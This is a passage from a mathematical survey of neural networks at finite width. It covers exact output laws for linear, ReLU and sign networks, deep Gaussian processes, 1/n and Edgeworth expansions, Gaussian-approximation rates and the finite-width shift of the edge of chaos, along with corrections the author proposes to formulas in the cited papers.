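The coefficient $w$ measures dependence between different output units at different inputs. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are orthogonal and $K_{11}=K_{22}=1$, then $w$ is the covariance of $f_1(x_1)^2$ and $f_2(x_2)^2$. With one hidden layer it is zero, because the two inputs produce independent hidden vectors. But at finite width these vectors are never exactly perpendicular, so the second-layer preactivations at the two inputs are slightly correlated. Correlation of either sign makes the squares positively correlated, and this effect grows with depth. At width 32 and depth 32, $v=2.20$ and $w=1.56$, whereas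 the first-order values are 1 and 0. Nica and Ortmann checked the exact formula against 65,536 simulated networks of this width at depths up to 32.

### One output at any number of inputs

For a single output unit, all three terms of the fourth cumulant contribute, and the coefficients add up to the same value for each pairing:

$$\Big[\big(1+\tfrac2n\big)^L-1\Big]\big(K_{12}K_{34}+K_{13}K_{24}+K_{14}K_{23}\big).$$

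This symmetry arises because the network has a much simpler description from the output end. Fix the output weights, which form a row vector. Multiplying this vector by the Gaussian weight matrix before it gives another Gaussian row vector, whose distribution depends on the first only through its length. Repeating this back to the input shows that

$$f(x)=\sqrt{A_1A_2\cdots A_L}\;g(x),$$

where $g$ is a Gaussian process with kernel $K$ and the $A_\ell$ are the same independent chi-squared factors as for one input. At any number of inputs, the random matrix $\Sigma$ can therefore be replaced by a random number times $K$ without changing the distribution of the outputs.

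With one hidden layer, the characteristic function at $P$ inputs is $(1+t^TKt/n)^{-n/2}$. For any depth, the density follows from a formula of Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan for $P$ outputs at one input, since those have the same joint distribution as one output at $P$ orthogonal inputs of equal length. If the inputs are linearly independent,

$$p(f)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det K}\,\Gamma(n/2)^L}\Big(\frac{n^L}{2^{L+1}\pi}\Big)^{P/2}G\Big(\frac{n^L f^TK^{-1}f}{2^{L+1}}\;\Big|\;0,\tfrac{n-P}2,\dots,\tfrac{n-P}2\Big),$$

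with $L$ copies of the last parameter. If an input is a combination of others, its output is the same combination of theirs.

Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2024), in *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs*, mistakenly identify the law for one hidden layer as a multivariate Student's t-distribution. The characteristic function of the network's output is a power and its density contains a Bessel function, whereas for a Student's t it is the other way round. The error matters in the tails, because the network's output has finite moments of every order and a Student's t does not.

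### Several outputs

With $D$ outputs, the output weights form a matrix with $D$ rows, and the argument from the output end produces $D\times D$ random matrices instead of numbers. Given the output weights, the product of that matrix with the next one has Gaussian columns, whose covariance is a $D\times D$ matrix $Q_L$ up to a constant. One can therefore replace the output weights by a square root of $Q_L$ and continue with a fresh Gaussian matrix that has only $D$ rows. Bassetti and colleagues use this to prove that, for hidden layers wider than $D$,

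$$F=U_L^T\cdots U_1^T\,G,\qquad U_\ell^TU_\ell=Q_\ell.$$

Here $F$ is the $D\times P$ matrix of outputs, and the rows of $G$ are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance $K$. The $Q_\ell$ are independent Wishart matrices, each distributed as $\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^nz_jz_j^T$ for independent standard Gaussian vectors $z_j$ with $D$ components.

The outputs are thus a mixture of Gaussians with covariance $K\otimes Q$, where $Q=U_L^T\cdots U_1^TU_1\cdots U_L$ describes the correlations and scale of the output units. The width enters only as a parameter. For a network with 10 outputs and hidden layers of width 1,000, a symmetric matrix with 55 distinct entries replaces each matrix of a million hidden weights. With one hidden layer, the Wishart average is elementary and gives the characteristic function $\det(I+TKT^T/n)^{-n/2}$ for a $D\times P$ matrix $T$ of Fourier variables.

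For linear convolutional networks, the output covariance involves random matrices even when there is only one output. Bassetti and colleagues study one-dimensional signals with periodic boundaries and a separate output weight for each position. Given the weights after the first layer, the covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ is a sum of $T_{rs}\,x_r\cdot x'_s$ over pairs of positions $r$ and $s$, where $x_r$ lists the channels of the signal at position $r$. The matrix $T$ is built from $L$ independent Wishart matrices with one row per position. As the number of channels grows, $T$ tends to a multiple of the identity, so only the terms with $r=s$ remain and weight sharing has no effect, as in the infinite-width recursion. With finitely many channels, there are also terms with $r\neq s$, which would be absent if every position had its own filter.

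### Conditioning on data

A mixture of Gaussians stays a mixture of Gaussians after conditioning on data with Gaussian noise. For one output, let $q=A_1\cdots A_L$. Given $q$, prediction is ordinary Gaussian-process regression with kernel $qK$. The data also change the distribution of $q$, since its prior density is multiplied by the probability density of the training targets under that value of $q$. With the notation used for infinite width, the average prediction at a new input is

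$$\mathbb E_{q\,|\,\mathbf t}\big[\,q\,\mathbf k^T(q\mathbf K+s^2I)^{-1}\mathbf t\,\big],$$

a one-dimensional integral over $q$. Bassetti and colleagues prove the version for several outputs, where $q$ becomes the matrix $Q$, and for convolutional networks. Hanin and Zlokapa had already expressed the normalising constant for one output through Meijer G-functions in 2023.

If the targets contain no noise, $q$ cancels from the average prediction, so finite width affects only the uncertainty. This holds at every depth. Consider a network with one hidden layer and as many training examples as hidden units, both large in number. For targets typical of an infinitely wide network, $\mathbf t^T\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf t$ is about the number of examples. If it is $r$ times as large, $q$ concentrates at $\sqrt r$. Targets twice as large as expected ($r=4$) therefore double the kernel, whereas at infinite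 width $q=1$ whatever the data.

With a fixed number of examples and growing width, $Q$ tends to the identity, and the data do not change the exponential rate at which other values become improbable. Bassetti and colleagues show that this changes if one divides the outputs by $\sqrt n$ and the noise variance by $n$. The matrices then concentrate at values that depend on the data, namely those that minimise

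$$\tfrac12\sum_\ell\big(\operatorname{tr}Q_\ell-\log\det Q_\ell\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf t^T(\mathbf K\otimes Q+s^2I)^{-1}\mathbf t.$$

They print the second term with a minus sign, but the data make poorly fitting matrices less probable, so the sign must be plus. There is no exact counterpart for deep networks with nonlinear activations. Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, derives an approximate normalising constant for when the number of examples grows in proportion to the width.

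### Bottlenecks and deep Gaussian processes

A narrow layer between two wide ones keeps $\Sigma$ random even in the limit. Suppose a wide layer feeds $H$ linear units, these feed a second wide layer, and that layer feeds the output. As the wide layers grow, the $H$ values become independent Gaussian processes $h_1,\dots,h_H$ of the input, and the output becomes a Gaussian process of $(h_1,\dots,h_H)$. Damianou and Lawrence introduced such compositions in 2013 as deep Gaussian processes.

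The covariance has a closed form when both kernels are squared-exponential, as they are when the wide layers consist of sine and cosine units with Gaussian weights. We set all variances and length scales to one and write $d$ for the distance between the inputs.

1. The difference $h_i(x)-h_i(x')$ is Gaussian with variance $\delta^2=2(1-e^{-d^2/2})$.
2. Given these differences, the output covariance is the product over $i$ of $\exp\big(-\tfrac12(h_i(x)-h_i(x'))^2\big)$.
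3. Each factor has mean $(1+\delta^2)^{-1/2}$, and the factors are independent.

The kernel is therefore

$$k_2(d)=\big[1+2(1-e^{-d^2/2})\big]^{-H/2}.$$

Lu, Yang and colleagues derived it for $H=1$ in *Interpretable deep Gaussian processes with moments* (2019), and Lu and Shafto obtained it for any $H$ from the sine and cosine network. At distance 1 with $H=1$, the two-layer kernel is $1/\sqrt{1.787}=0.748$, compared with $e^{-1/2}=0.607$ for a single layer. At large distances the single-layer kernel falls to zero, but the two-layer kernel levels off at $1/\sqrt3=0.577$, because the two values of $h$ stay within a few units of each other however far apart the inputs are.

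This model is exactly Gaussian at a single input, because the variance of the output given $h$ is always one. It departs from Gaussian behaviour only at two or more inputs. For two inputs at distance 1, the average of $f(x)^2f(x')^2$ is $1+2(1+2\delta^2)^{-1/2}=2.247$, whereas a Gaussian process with the same covariance has $1+2(0.748)^2=2.119$. Lu and colleagues omit the factor 2 in both expressions but still conclude that the model has the larger fourth moment.

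Pleiss and Cunningham (2021) show in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* that if the last layer is a Gaussian process given the earlier ones, the whole model is Gaussian exactly when the conditional covariance matrix is not random. The proof applies Jensen's inequality to the exponential function to show that the model's characteristic function is at least that of the Gaussian with the same covariance, and that the two agree everywhere only if the conditional covariance is constant.

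They also prove that deep Gaussian processes become ordinary ones as the layers widen if the kernels scale suitably with dimension, which here means giving the second kernel squared length scale $H$. The kernel at distance 1 is then 0.748 for $H=1$, 0.718 for $H=2$ and 0.685 for $H=10$, and it tends to $\exp(e^{-1/2}-1)=0.675$, the value of the infinite-width recursion. In their experiments, deep Gaussian processes often had the best test performance at width 1 or 2. A model of width 1 could fit a sudden jump in the data that a very wide model could not.

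Lu and Shafto also compute a tangent kernel for the bottleneck network with $H=1$, training the weights after each wide layer and keeping the random features fixed. Averaged over networks, the kernel is $k_2+e^{-d^2/2}k_2^3$, which is 2 at distance 0 and about 1.00 at distance 1. In any one network, the tangent kernel depends on the slope of the second process at that network's bottleneck values. Training changes both the slope and the values, so the averaged formula does not describe training the way a tangent kernel does at infinite width.

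### A third layer

With a third squared-exponential layer and $H=1$ throughout, the kernel is the average of the two-layer formula over the random distance between the values of the first process:

$$k_3(d)=\mathbb E\big[(3-2c)^{-1/2}\big],\qquad c=e^{-\delta^2Z^2/2},$$

with $Z$ a standard Gaussian. Lu and colleagues write that for more than two layers an "exact closed form seems unlikely", and nobody has found an elementary one. But the integrand is a power series in $c$, and the mean of $c^m$ is $(1+m\delta^2)^{-1/2}$, so

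$$k_3(d)=\frac1{\sqrt3}\sum_{m\ge0}\binom{2m}m\frac{1}{6^m\sqrt{1+m\delta^2}}.$$

Each term is eventually about two thirds of the previous one, and the sum at distance 1 is 0.846. Lu and colleagues propose a recursion for deeper models that inserts the two-layer kernel back into the two-layer formula, as if the first two layers together were Gaussian. This gives 0.815. The recursion always underestimates the kernel at distinct inputs, because $(3-2c)^{-1/2}$ is convex in $c$ and the recursion evaluates it at the mean of $c$.

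Numerical computation remains practical for deep networks here, because the next layer depends on a pair of inputs only through the distance between their current values. Each extra layer therefore adds a single one-dimensional integral of a function on a grid.

### ReLU networks at two inputs

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the joint law at two inputs is still explicit. Suppose that the preactivations $u$ and $v$ of a unit at the two inputs have variance one and correlation $\rho=\cos\theta$, and that there is no output bias. Write $a=C_W/n$ for the variance of an output weight and $b=a(1-\rho^2)$. The hidden units are independent, so the characteristic function is $\psi(t,t')^n$ with

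$$\psi(t,t')=\mathbb E\Big[e^{-\frac a2(t\phi(u)+t'\phi(v))^2}\Big].$$

Split the plane of $(u,v)$ into its four quadrants. Where both are negative, the exponential is 1. In each of the others it is a Gaussian function, and its product with the density of $(u,v)$ is another Gaussian density up to a constant. What remains is the probability that a pair of correlated Gaussians lies in a quadrant, which depends only on the angle whose cosine is the correlation. The sum is

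$$2\pi\psi=\pi-\theta+\frac{\arccos\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+bt^2}}}{\sqrt{1+at^2}}+\frac{\arccos\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+bt'^2}}}{\sqrt{1+at'^2}}+\frac{\pi-\arccos\tilde\rho}{\sqrt{1+a(t^2+2\rho tt'+t'^2)}},$$

$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\rho-b\,tt'}{\sqrt{(1+bt^2)(1+bt'^2)}}.$$

At $t'=0$ this reduces to $\psi=\tfrac12\big(1+(1+at^2)^{-1/2}\big)$, which is the mixture of an inactive unit and a linear unit found for one input. With two inputs this description fails because the sign of $u$ is not independent of the size of $v$, so the preactivations of a unit that is active at both inputs are no longer jointly Gaussian.

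A second hidden layer requires the average of $\psi^n$ over the random matrix $\Sigma$, and no formula for this is known. The difficulty already appears in the covariance. In a linear network, the average of a polynomial in the entries of the next $\Sigma$ is a polynomial of the same degree in the current entries, so the moments satisfy a closed recursion. For ReLU, the conditional mean of the next off-diagonal entry involves the correlation map $\kappa$, which is not a polynomial, so no finite set of moments of the current $\Sigma$ determines that entry's average. For activations such as $x^2$, the degree doubles at each layer, but the calculation still ends because the first covariance matrix is fixed.

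Very narrow ReLU networks can be solved by hand. With two hidden layers of width 1 and orthogonal inputs, the output correlation is $1/\pi\approx0.318$. At width 2, enumerating which units are active and integrating over the angle between the two activation vectors gives $1/\pi+1/(2\pi^2)\approx0.369$, compared with 0.494 at infinite width. For larger networks, Nica and Ortmann evaluate a first-order recursion numerically, and other work tracks the angle between the inputs from layer to layer.

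### Orthant probabilities

With $P$ inputs, a second difficulty arises even for one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit has $2^P$ possible patterns of activity, and calculating $\psi$ requires the probability that $P$ correlated Gaussians with mean zero have a given pattern of signs. Flipping the signs of some variables turns this into the probability that all are positive, called an orthant probability. This probability is the fraction of a sphere in $P$ dimensions that lies on the positive side of $P$ planes through the centre.

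For $P=2$ this is an arc of a circle, which gives the step-function formula $p_2=(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$. For $P=3$ it is a spherical triangle, whose area is elementary because it depends only on the sum of its angles. With correlations $\rho_{ab}$,

$$p_3=\frac18+\frac{\arcsin\rho_{12}+\arcsin\rho_{13}+\arcsin\rho_{23}}{4\pi}.$$

For $P=4$ the region is a spherical tetrahedron, and its volume has no elementary formula in general. Some special cases do have one. For example, $p_P=1/(P+1)$ when all correlations are $\tfrac12$.

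The covariance formulas of earlier sections avoid this problem because they involve only two inputs at a time, but the fourth cumulant of a ReLU network does not avoid it. With one hidden layer, this cumulant contains $\mathbb E[\phi(u_1)\phi(u_2)\phi(u_3)\phi(u_4)]$, where $u_a$ is the preactivation at input $a$. Differentiating this expectation with respect to the covariances $K_{12}$ and $K_{34}$, using the same identity that links the covariance of $\phi$ to that of $\phi'$, gives the average of the product of the four step functions $\phi'(u_a)$, which is the orthant probability $p_4$. Derivatives of elementary functions are elementary, so an elementary formula for the cumulant at four arbitrary inputs would yield one for $p_4$.

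With the sign activation, depth adds no difficulty of its own, which isolates this obstacle. With $C_W=1$, no biases and two inputs, $\Sigma$ depends only on the number $m$ of units whose signs differ between the inputs, and the correlation of the next layer is $1-2m/n$. If the current correlation is $\cos\theta$, $m$ is binomial with $n$ trials and probability $\theta/\pi$, so the joint output law is a mixture of $n+1$ bivariate Gaussians. The mixture weights come from multiplying $(n+1)\times(n+1)$ matrices with elementary entries, one for each hidden layer after the first. For first-layer correlation 0.5 and two hidden layers, the output correlation is 0.233 at width 10 and 0.216 at infinite width.

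The same method works for three inputs, using the formula for $p_3$. For four inputs, the matrix entries contain $p_4$, but a computer can still evaluate them. The derivative of $p_4$ with respect to any one correlation is elementary, so $p_4$ can be written as a one-dimensional integral over a path of correlations that starts at independence.

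## Expansions in inverse width

For nearly every activation, the output law can be expanded in powers of $1/n$ around the Gaussian limit, even where no closed formula is known, as for deep ReLU networks at several inputs or tanh networks at a single input. Yaida derived the first terms for deep networks in 2019 with methods from theoretical physics, and Roberts, Yaida and Hanin developed the expansion much further in their book. Hanin later proved the central statements.

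### Why high cumulants are small

The output cumulant of order $2k$ is a sum of $k$-th cumulants of entries of $\Sigma$, and each entry is an average over $n$ units. The cumulants of independent variables add, and dividing a variable by $n$ divides its $k$-th cumulant by $n^k$. The $k$-th cumulant of an average of $n$ independent copies is therefore $n\cdot n^{-k}=n^{1-k}$ times that of one copy, which is the size the first section gave for the output cumulant of order $2k$.

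From the second layer on, the units are weakly dependent. The squares of two units have a covariance of order $1/n$, so averaging over all pairs adds a term of order $1/n$ to the variance of $\Sigma$, the same order as the variance that independent units would produce. Hanin proved that the dependence does not change the order in $n$ of any cumulant, including cumulants of the network's derivatives with respect to its input.

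### The recursions at one input

At a single input, $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ is a random number with mean $m_\ell$ and variance $V_\ell$. The fourth cumulant of a unit in layer $\ell$ is $3V_\ell$. Define

$$F(v)=C_b+C_W\,\mathbb E[\phi(\sqrt v\,Z)^2],\qquad S(v)=C_W^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\phi(\sqrt v\,Z)^2],$$

with $Z$ a standard Gaussian. Given $\Sigma^{(\ell)}=v$, the next variance has mean $F(v)$ and variance $S(v)/n$. Averaging over $v$ gives two exact equations:

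$$m_{\ell+1}=\mathbb E[F(\Sigma^{(\ell)})],\qquad V_{\ell+1}=\frac1n\,\mathbb E[S(\Sigma^{(\ell)})]+\mathrm{Var}[F(\Sigma^{(\ell)})].$$

They are not yet a recursion, because the right-hand sides depend on the whole distribution of $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$. But this distribution is narrow, so one can expand $F$ and $S$ around $m_\ell$:

$$m_{\ell+1}=F(m_\ell)+\tfrac12F''(m_\ell)V_\ell+O(n^{-2}),\qquad V_{\ell+1}=\frac{S(m_\ell)}n+F'(m_\ell)^2\,V_\ell+O(n^{-2}).$$

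The starting values are $m_1=K^{(1)}$ and $V_1=0$. Each layer multiplies the variance from the previous layer by $F'^2$ and adds new noise $S/n$. When $\phi(x)=x^2$, the function $F$ is quadratic, so the first equation is exact and reproduces the variance $27+288/n$ from the first section.

The third cumulant of $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$, which determines the sixth cumulant of the output, does not appear at this order because it is of size $n^{-2}$. This is why the system can be solved step by step. To leading order, the cumulant of order $2k$ in one layer depends only on cumulants of order $2k$ or less in the layer before. For the third cumulant $T_\ell$ of $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$, the same kind of calculation gives

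$$T_{\ell+1}=\frac{S_3}{n^2}+\frac3n\,F'S'\,V_\ell+3F'^2F''\,V_\ell^2+F'^3\,T_\ell+O(n^{-3}),$$

where $S_3$ is the third cumulant of $C_W\phi(\sqrt{m_\ell}\,Z)^2$ and all functions are evaluated at $m_\ell$. Hanin prints the term in $V_\ell^2$ with the coefficient $-\tfrac32$ instead of 3. The sign must be positive, because a convex function of a nearly Gaussian variable is skewed to the right.

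### Solutions for ReLU and tanh

For the normalised ReLU with $C_W=1$, no biases and an input with $K^{(1)}=1$, $F(v)=v$ and $S(v)=5v^2$. The recursion becomes $V_{\ell+1}=V_\ell+5/n$, so after $L$ hidden layers $V=5L/n$ and the fourth cumulant of the output is $15L/n$. Keeping the exact average $\mathbb E[S]=5(1+V_\ell)$ changes the recursion to $V_{\ell+1}=(1+5/n)V_\ell+5/n$, which gives the exact fourth cumulant $3[(1+5/n)^L-1]$ found earlier. At width 100 with four hidden layers, the first-order value is 0.60 and the exact one is 0.65.

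For tanh at the end of the edge of chaos, where $C_b=0$ and $C_W=1$, the variance falls in proportion to $1/\ell$. There $F'\approx1-2/\ell$, so saturation damps the inherited fluctuations. The ratio $v=V/m^2$ then follows $v_{\ell+1}\approx(1-2/\ell)\,v_\ell+2/n$, whose solution at depth $L$ is $v=2L/(3n)$. The fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance is therefore about $2L/n$, compared with $6L/n$ for a linear network and $15L/n$ for ReLU. Hanin proved that the same constant holds for a class of odd activations resembling tanh. Hanin's constant for the sixth cumulant is $28/15$, but the corrected recursion gives $16/15$.

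The derivative of the output with respect to an input component fluctuates more than the output. In the same networks, the derivative's fourth cumulant divided by its squared variance is about $8L/n$. Large signals push tanh units towards saturation, where the slope is small, so fluctuations in signal size add to the fluctuations the derivative would have in a linear network.

### Several inputs

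With several inputs the expansion works in the same way, except that $\Sigma$ is a matrix. Let $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$ be the matrices of two successive layers, and let $F_{12}$ be the one-layer formula for inputs 1 and 2, as a function of $\Sigma_{11}$, $\Sigma_{22}$ and $\Sigma_{12}$. Then

$$\mathbb E[\Sigma'_{12}]=F_{12}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\partial_i\partial_jF_{12}\;\mathrm{Cov}[\Sigma_i,\Sigma_j]+O(n^{-2}),$$

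$$\mathrm{Cov}[\Sigma'_{12},\Sigma'_{34}]=\frac{C_W^2}n\,\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(u_1)\phi(u_2),\phi(u_3)\phi(u_4)]+\sum_{i,k}\partial_iF_{12}\,\partial_kF_{34}\;\mathrm{Cov}[\Sigma_i,\Sigma_k]+O(n^{-2}).$$

Here $i$ and $j$ run over the entries 11, 22 and 12, and $k$ over 33, 44 and 34. The $u_a$ are Gaussian with the mean covariance of the current layer, and everything on the right is evaluated at that mean. Nica and Ortmann prove both recursions. They replace the derivatives of $F$ with Gaussian averages against Hermite polynomials, so the formulas also hold for activations with a kink.

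The first equation gives the finite-width correction to the kernel. Take a normalised ReLU network with two hidden layers and two orthogonal inputs with $K^{(1)}=1$. All derivatives of $F$ and all covariances are elementary, and the output correlation comes out as

$$0.494-\frac{0.286}n+O(n^{-2}).$$

At width 2 this is 0.351, whereas the exact value from the previous section is 0.369. At width 100 the correction is only 0.003.

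The second equation requires a lot of computation. For 100 inputs, $\Sigma$ has 5,050 distinct entries, which have about 12.8 million distinct covariances. The equation's first term is an average over four correlated Gaussians, so for ReLU at four different inputs it involves the orthant probability that has no elementary formula. Nica and Ortmann evaluate the ReLU recursions numerically for two inputs, where only integrals over angles remain.

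### Diagrams and the tangent kernel

The number of terms grows quickly for quantities that involve gradients. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) organise the calculation with Feynman diagrams, where each graph stands for one term. Drawing all the graphs allowed at order $1/n$ replaces a long algebraic derivation. Their first-order equations for the neural tangent kernel, solved numerically for arbitrary inputs, agree with sampled networks of width about 20 or more.

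They also prove that for ReLU and other scale-invariant activations the diagonal of the tangent kernel has no finite-width corrections. A symmetry explains this for the mean. Reversing the sign of all the weights into a hidden unit reverses its preactivation but leaves the sum of the preactivation's squared derivatives unchanged, so the unit is active with probability one half whatever the size of that sum. For the normalised ReLU without biases and an input of variance one, the mean of $\Theta(x,x)$ is therefore exactly $L+1$ at every width.

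### The para-Gaussian law

The expansion also gives a density. Let $f$ be any bounded function of one output $z$. Given $\Sigma=v$, its average is $\mathbb E[f(\sqrt v\,Z)]$. Differentiating this with respect to $v$ gives $\tfrac12\mathbb E[f''(\sqrt v\,Z)]$, because the Gaussian density satisfies the heat equation. Now expand around the mean $m$ of $\Sigma$ and average over $\Sigma$. The first-order term vanishes, since $\Sigma-m$ has mean zero, and

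$$\mathbb E[f(z)]\approx\mathbb E[f(\sqrt m\,Z)]+\frac V8\,\mathbb E[f''''(\sqrt m\,Z)].$$

Four integrations by parts move the derivatives from $f$ to the Gaussian density, where they produce a Hermite polynomial. With $m=1$ and fourth cumulant $\kappa_4=3V$, the density is

$$p(x)\approx\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left[1+\frac{\kappa_4}{24}\,(x^4-6x^2+3)\right].$$

Nica and Ortmann call this the para-Gaussian law. For several inputs and outputs, the correction is a sum of fourth-order Hermite polynomials in several variables, with the fourth cumulants as coefficients. This correction, mentioned in the first section, reduces the total variation error from order $n^{-1}$ to order $n^{-2}$. The proof assumes that the depth is fixed and that the infinite-width kernel matrix is invertible on the chosen inputs.

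The polynomial changes sign at $|x|=0.74$ and $|x|=2.33$, near where the exact density of a wide network crosses the Gaussian. Integrating the size of the correction gives a total variation error of about $0.058\,\kappa_4$ for the Gaussian. For ReLU networks of width 100 with 2, 4 and 8 hidden layers, this is about 0.018, 0.038 and 0.084. Nica and Ortmann compared the Gaussian and para-Gaussian laws with $2^{24}$ simulated ReLU networks at these three depths, and the para-Gaussian law was closer.

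The law also describes how two outputs $x$ and $y$ at the same input depend on each other. If each has variance one, their joint density divided by the product of their separate densities is about $1+\frac V4(x^2-1)(y^2-1)$. In the Gaussian limit this ratio is 1 everywhere.

The para-Gaussian law at one layer also determines its parameters at the next, which are the mean covariance and the fourth cumulant. They can be computed because an average under the law is a Gaussian average with one extra factor in the integrand.

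### Higher orders

Celli (2026), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs*, carries the expansion to any order. An Edgeworth expansion is the classical refinement of the central limit theorem by Hermite polynomials. For one output at one input, choose a reference variance $K$ and let $Q=(\Sigma-K)/K$. Celli's density is the Gaussian one with variance $K$ times

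$$1+\sum_{k=1}^{2m-1}\frac{\mathbb E[Q^k]}{2^k\,k!}\,\mathrm{He}_{2k}\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt K}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{He}_{2k}$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $2k$ with leading coefficient one. The total variation error is at most of order $n^{-m}$ for every $m$. If the reference covariance is the exact mean of $\Sigma$, it is also at least of that order, so the rate cannot be improved.

If $K$ is instead the infinite-width kernel, the expansion also has a second-degree term, which corrects the covariance. Nica and Ortmann start from the mean covariance, so their expansion has no such term. For $m=2$ the two approaches have the same error rate. Celli's expansion has an additional sixth-degree term, but its coefficient is of order $n^{-2}$, no larger than the error.

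For one hidden layer of normalised ReLU units, the factor begins

$$1+\frac5{8n}\,\mathrm{He}_4(x)+\frac{11}{12n^2}\,\mathrm{He}_6(x)+\cdots$$

In Celli's simulations, the expansions that stop at degree 4 or 6 were mostly more accurate than the Gaussian at small widths. The version with an eighth-degree term was less accurate there and was generally the best only at very large widths. Celli attributes this to the oscillation of high-degree polynomials, a familiar weakness of Edgeworth expansions. But at width 20, the eighth-degree coefficient printed for this example is 0.039, nearly sixty times the value given by its definition, $\mathbb E[Q^4]/384 \approx 0.0007$. That error alone would cause strong oscillations, so the comparison exaggerates the weakness.

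The expansion can also replace the true prior in Bayesian prediction. For any bounded continuous likelihood, the error of the posterior at the training inputs is again of order $n^{-m}$. With Gaussian noise, the approximate posterior has an explicit form, the Gaussian-process posterior multiplied by a polynomial. However, the constant in the error bound can be large if the data are improbable under the Gaussian limit, because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the data.

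### Rates for the plain Gaussian approximation

Several theorems bound the distance to the Gaussian limit without computing a correction. Many use a Wasserstein distance, the smallest typical gap between draws from two distributions over all ways of pairing the draws.

Basteri and Trevisan proved the first such bound for deep networks with Gaussian weights, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$. The fluctuations of $\Sigma$ are also of this order, and comparing the network with its limit separately for each draw of $\Sigma$ naturally gives this rate. Averaging over $\Sigma$ first removes the first-order term, as in the derivation of the para-Gaussian law, and leaves an error of order $1/n$. Trevisan (2023) and Celli and Peccati (2025) obtained this faster rate for any finite set of inputs on which the limiting kernel matrix is invertible.

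These bounds may be of little use for large data sets. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* shows that, for one hidden layer with a polynomial activation, the constant in Basteri and Trevisan's bound grows at most as the square root of the number of inputs $P$. The bound is then of order $\sqrt{P/n}$, so it is informative only if the width $n$ is at least comparable to $P$. Measuring the error per input removes this growth and leads to a bound of order $n^{-1/2}$ on the largest gap between the network and its Gaussian approximation over a bounded region of inputs, though only for the same shallow networks.

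When the weights are not Gaussian, the preactivations are not exactly Gaussian given the previous layer, which makes the proofs harder. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gave the first Wasserstein bound for general weight distributions and Lipschitz (bounded-slope) activations, but its rate for one hidden layer is only $n^{-1/6}$. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) improved the rate to $n^{-1/2}$ at any fixed depth, for weights with enough finite moments and Gaussian biases. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extended such bounds to a stronger Wasserstein distance, based on the mean squared gap.

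Celli's bounds for general weights also allow the depth $L$ to grow with the width $n$, up to order $(\log_2 n)^{1/3}$, which is only 2.7 at a width of one million. For Gaussian weights and a ReLU network at one input, the bound improves to order $L/n$, the same order as the fourth cumulant.

### Where the expansion fails

All the error bounds in the expansion assume a fixed depth. Each layer adds a similar amount to the fourth cumulant, so the first correction is of order $L/n$, and later corrections grow as higher powers of $L/n$. When $L/n$ is of order one, every order of the expansion matters. In a ReLU network of width 64 with 32 hidden layers, the first-order recursion gives $V=2.5$, but the exact value is 10.1. Nica and Ortmann's simulations show the same underestimate for two different inputs, a case with no exact formula.

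Inserting the exact fourth cumulant into the para-Gaussian law does not cure this. The sixth moment of the law, relative to a Gaussian, is $1+\kappa_4$. At width 100, the exact values from the earlier table show how far this falls short:

| Hidden layers | Para-Gaussian | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 2.43 | 3.15 |
| 32 | 12.3 | 99 |

The density itself also becomes negative at $|x|=\sqrt3$ once $\kappa_4$ exceeds 4, because the correction factor there is $1-\kappa_4/4$. For ReLU networks of width 100, this happens with 18 or more hidden layers.

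The thin tails noted in the first section remain at every finite order because, as Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan point out, each truncated expansion is a Gaussian density times a polynomial. For example, a linear network with one hidden layer of width 4 and output variance one has the exact density $\tfrac12(1+2|x|)e^{-2|x|}$. At six standard deviations, the para-Gaussian density is about one hundredth of the exact one, and at ten it is smaller by a factor of about $5\times10^{11}$.

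### The shift of the edge of chaos

The growth of the corrections with $L/n$ also explains a disagreement about the edge of chaos. Perturbative calculations by Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022) and by Terin (2026) found that the critical point does not move at order $1/n$, but simulations found it at a larger weight variance. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* resolves this with the random factors, described earlier, by which each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs. The logarithm of such a factor has mean

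$$\ln\chi+\frac{a_1}n,\qquad a_1\approx-\frac12\left(\frac{3\,\mathbb E[\phi'^4]}{\mathbb E[\phi'^2]^2}-1\right).$$

The main part of $a_1$ comes from taking the logarithm, since a factor $1+\epsilon$ with mean one has a logarithm with mean about $-\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}[\epsilon]$. Smaller contributions come from fluctuations in the size of the signal and from the alignment of the difference between the inputs with the signal. For ReLU the smaller contributions vanish and $a_1=-5/2$, so preserving the typical distance requires $C_W=2e^{5/(2n)}$, or 2.08 at width 64.

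For tanh with $C_b=0.05$, $a_1$ is about $-1.68$. Squared gradients follow the same random steps, so this value explains the fall to 0.08 over 96 layers of width 64 reported earlier. The mean squared distance, however, grows on the infinite-width edge at a rate of roughly $0.3/n$ per layer, so the weight variance that preserves the mean is below that edge.

The perturbative calculations average over networks of width $n$ at fixed depth $L$. A shift of order $1/n$ in the critical point then changes the result by a factor $e^{cL/n}\approx1+cL/n$ for some constant $c$, which looks like any other first-order correction. The shift appears as a moved threshold only when the depth is comparable to the width.

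In simulations of tanh networks, the measured mean step agreed with the formula to within 1 to 2% at widths 64 and 256. The first-order formula for the shift in $C_W$ fails near the end of the edge, where $C_b=0$. There the critical $C_W$ exceeds its infinite-width value of 1 by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$ instead of $1/n$, and is 1.31 at width 64 and 1.13 at width 256. Orthogonal weight matrices remove one source of noise because they preserve the length of every vector up to a constant factor. The measured shift is about a quarter as large with these matrices, but it is 13 to 18% below the theoretical value, and this gap is unexplained.

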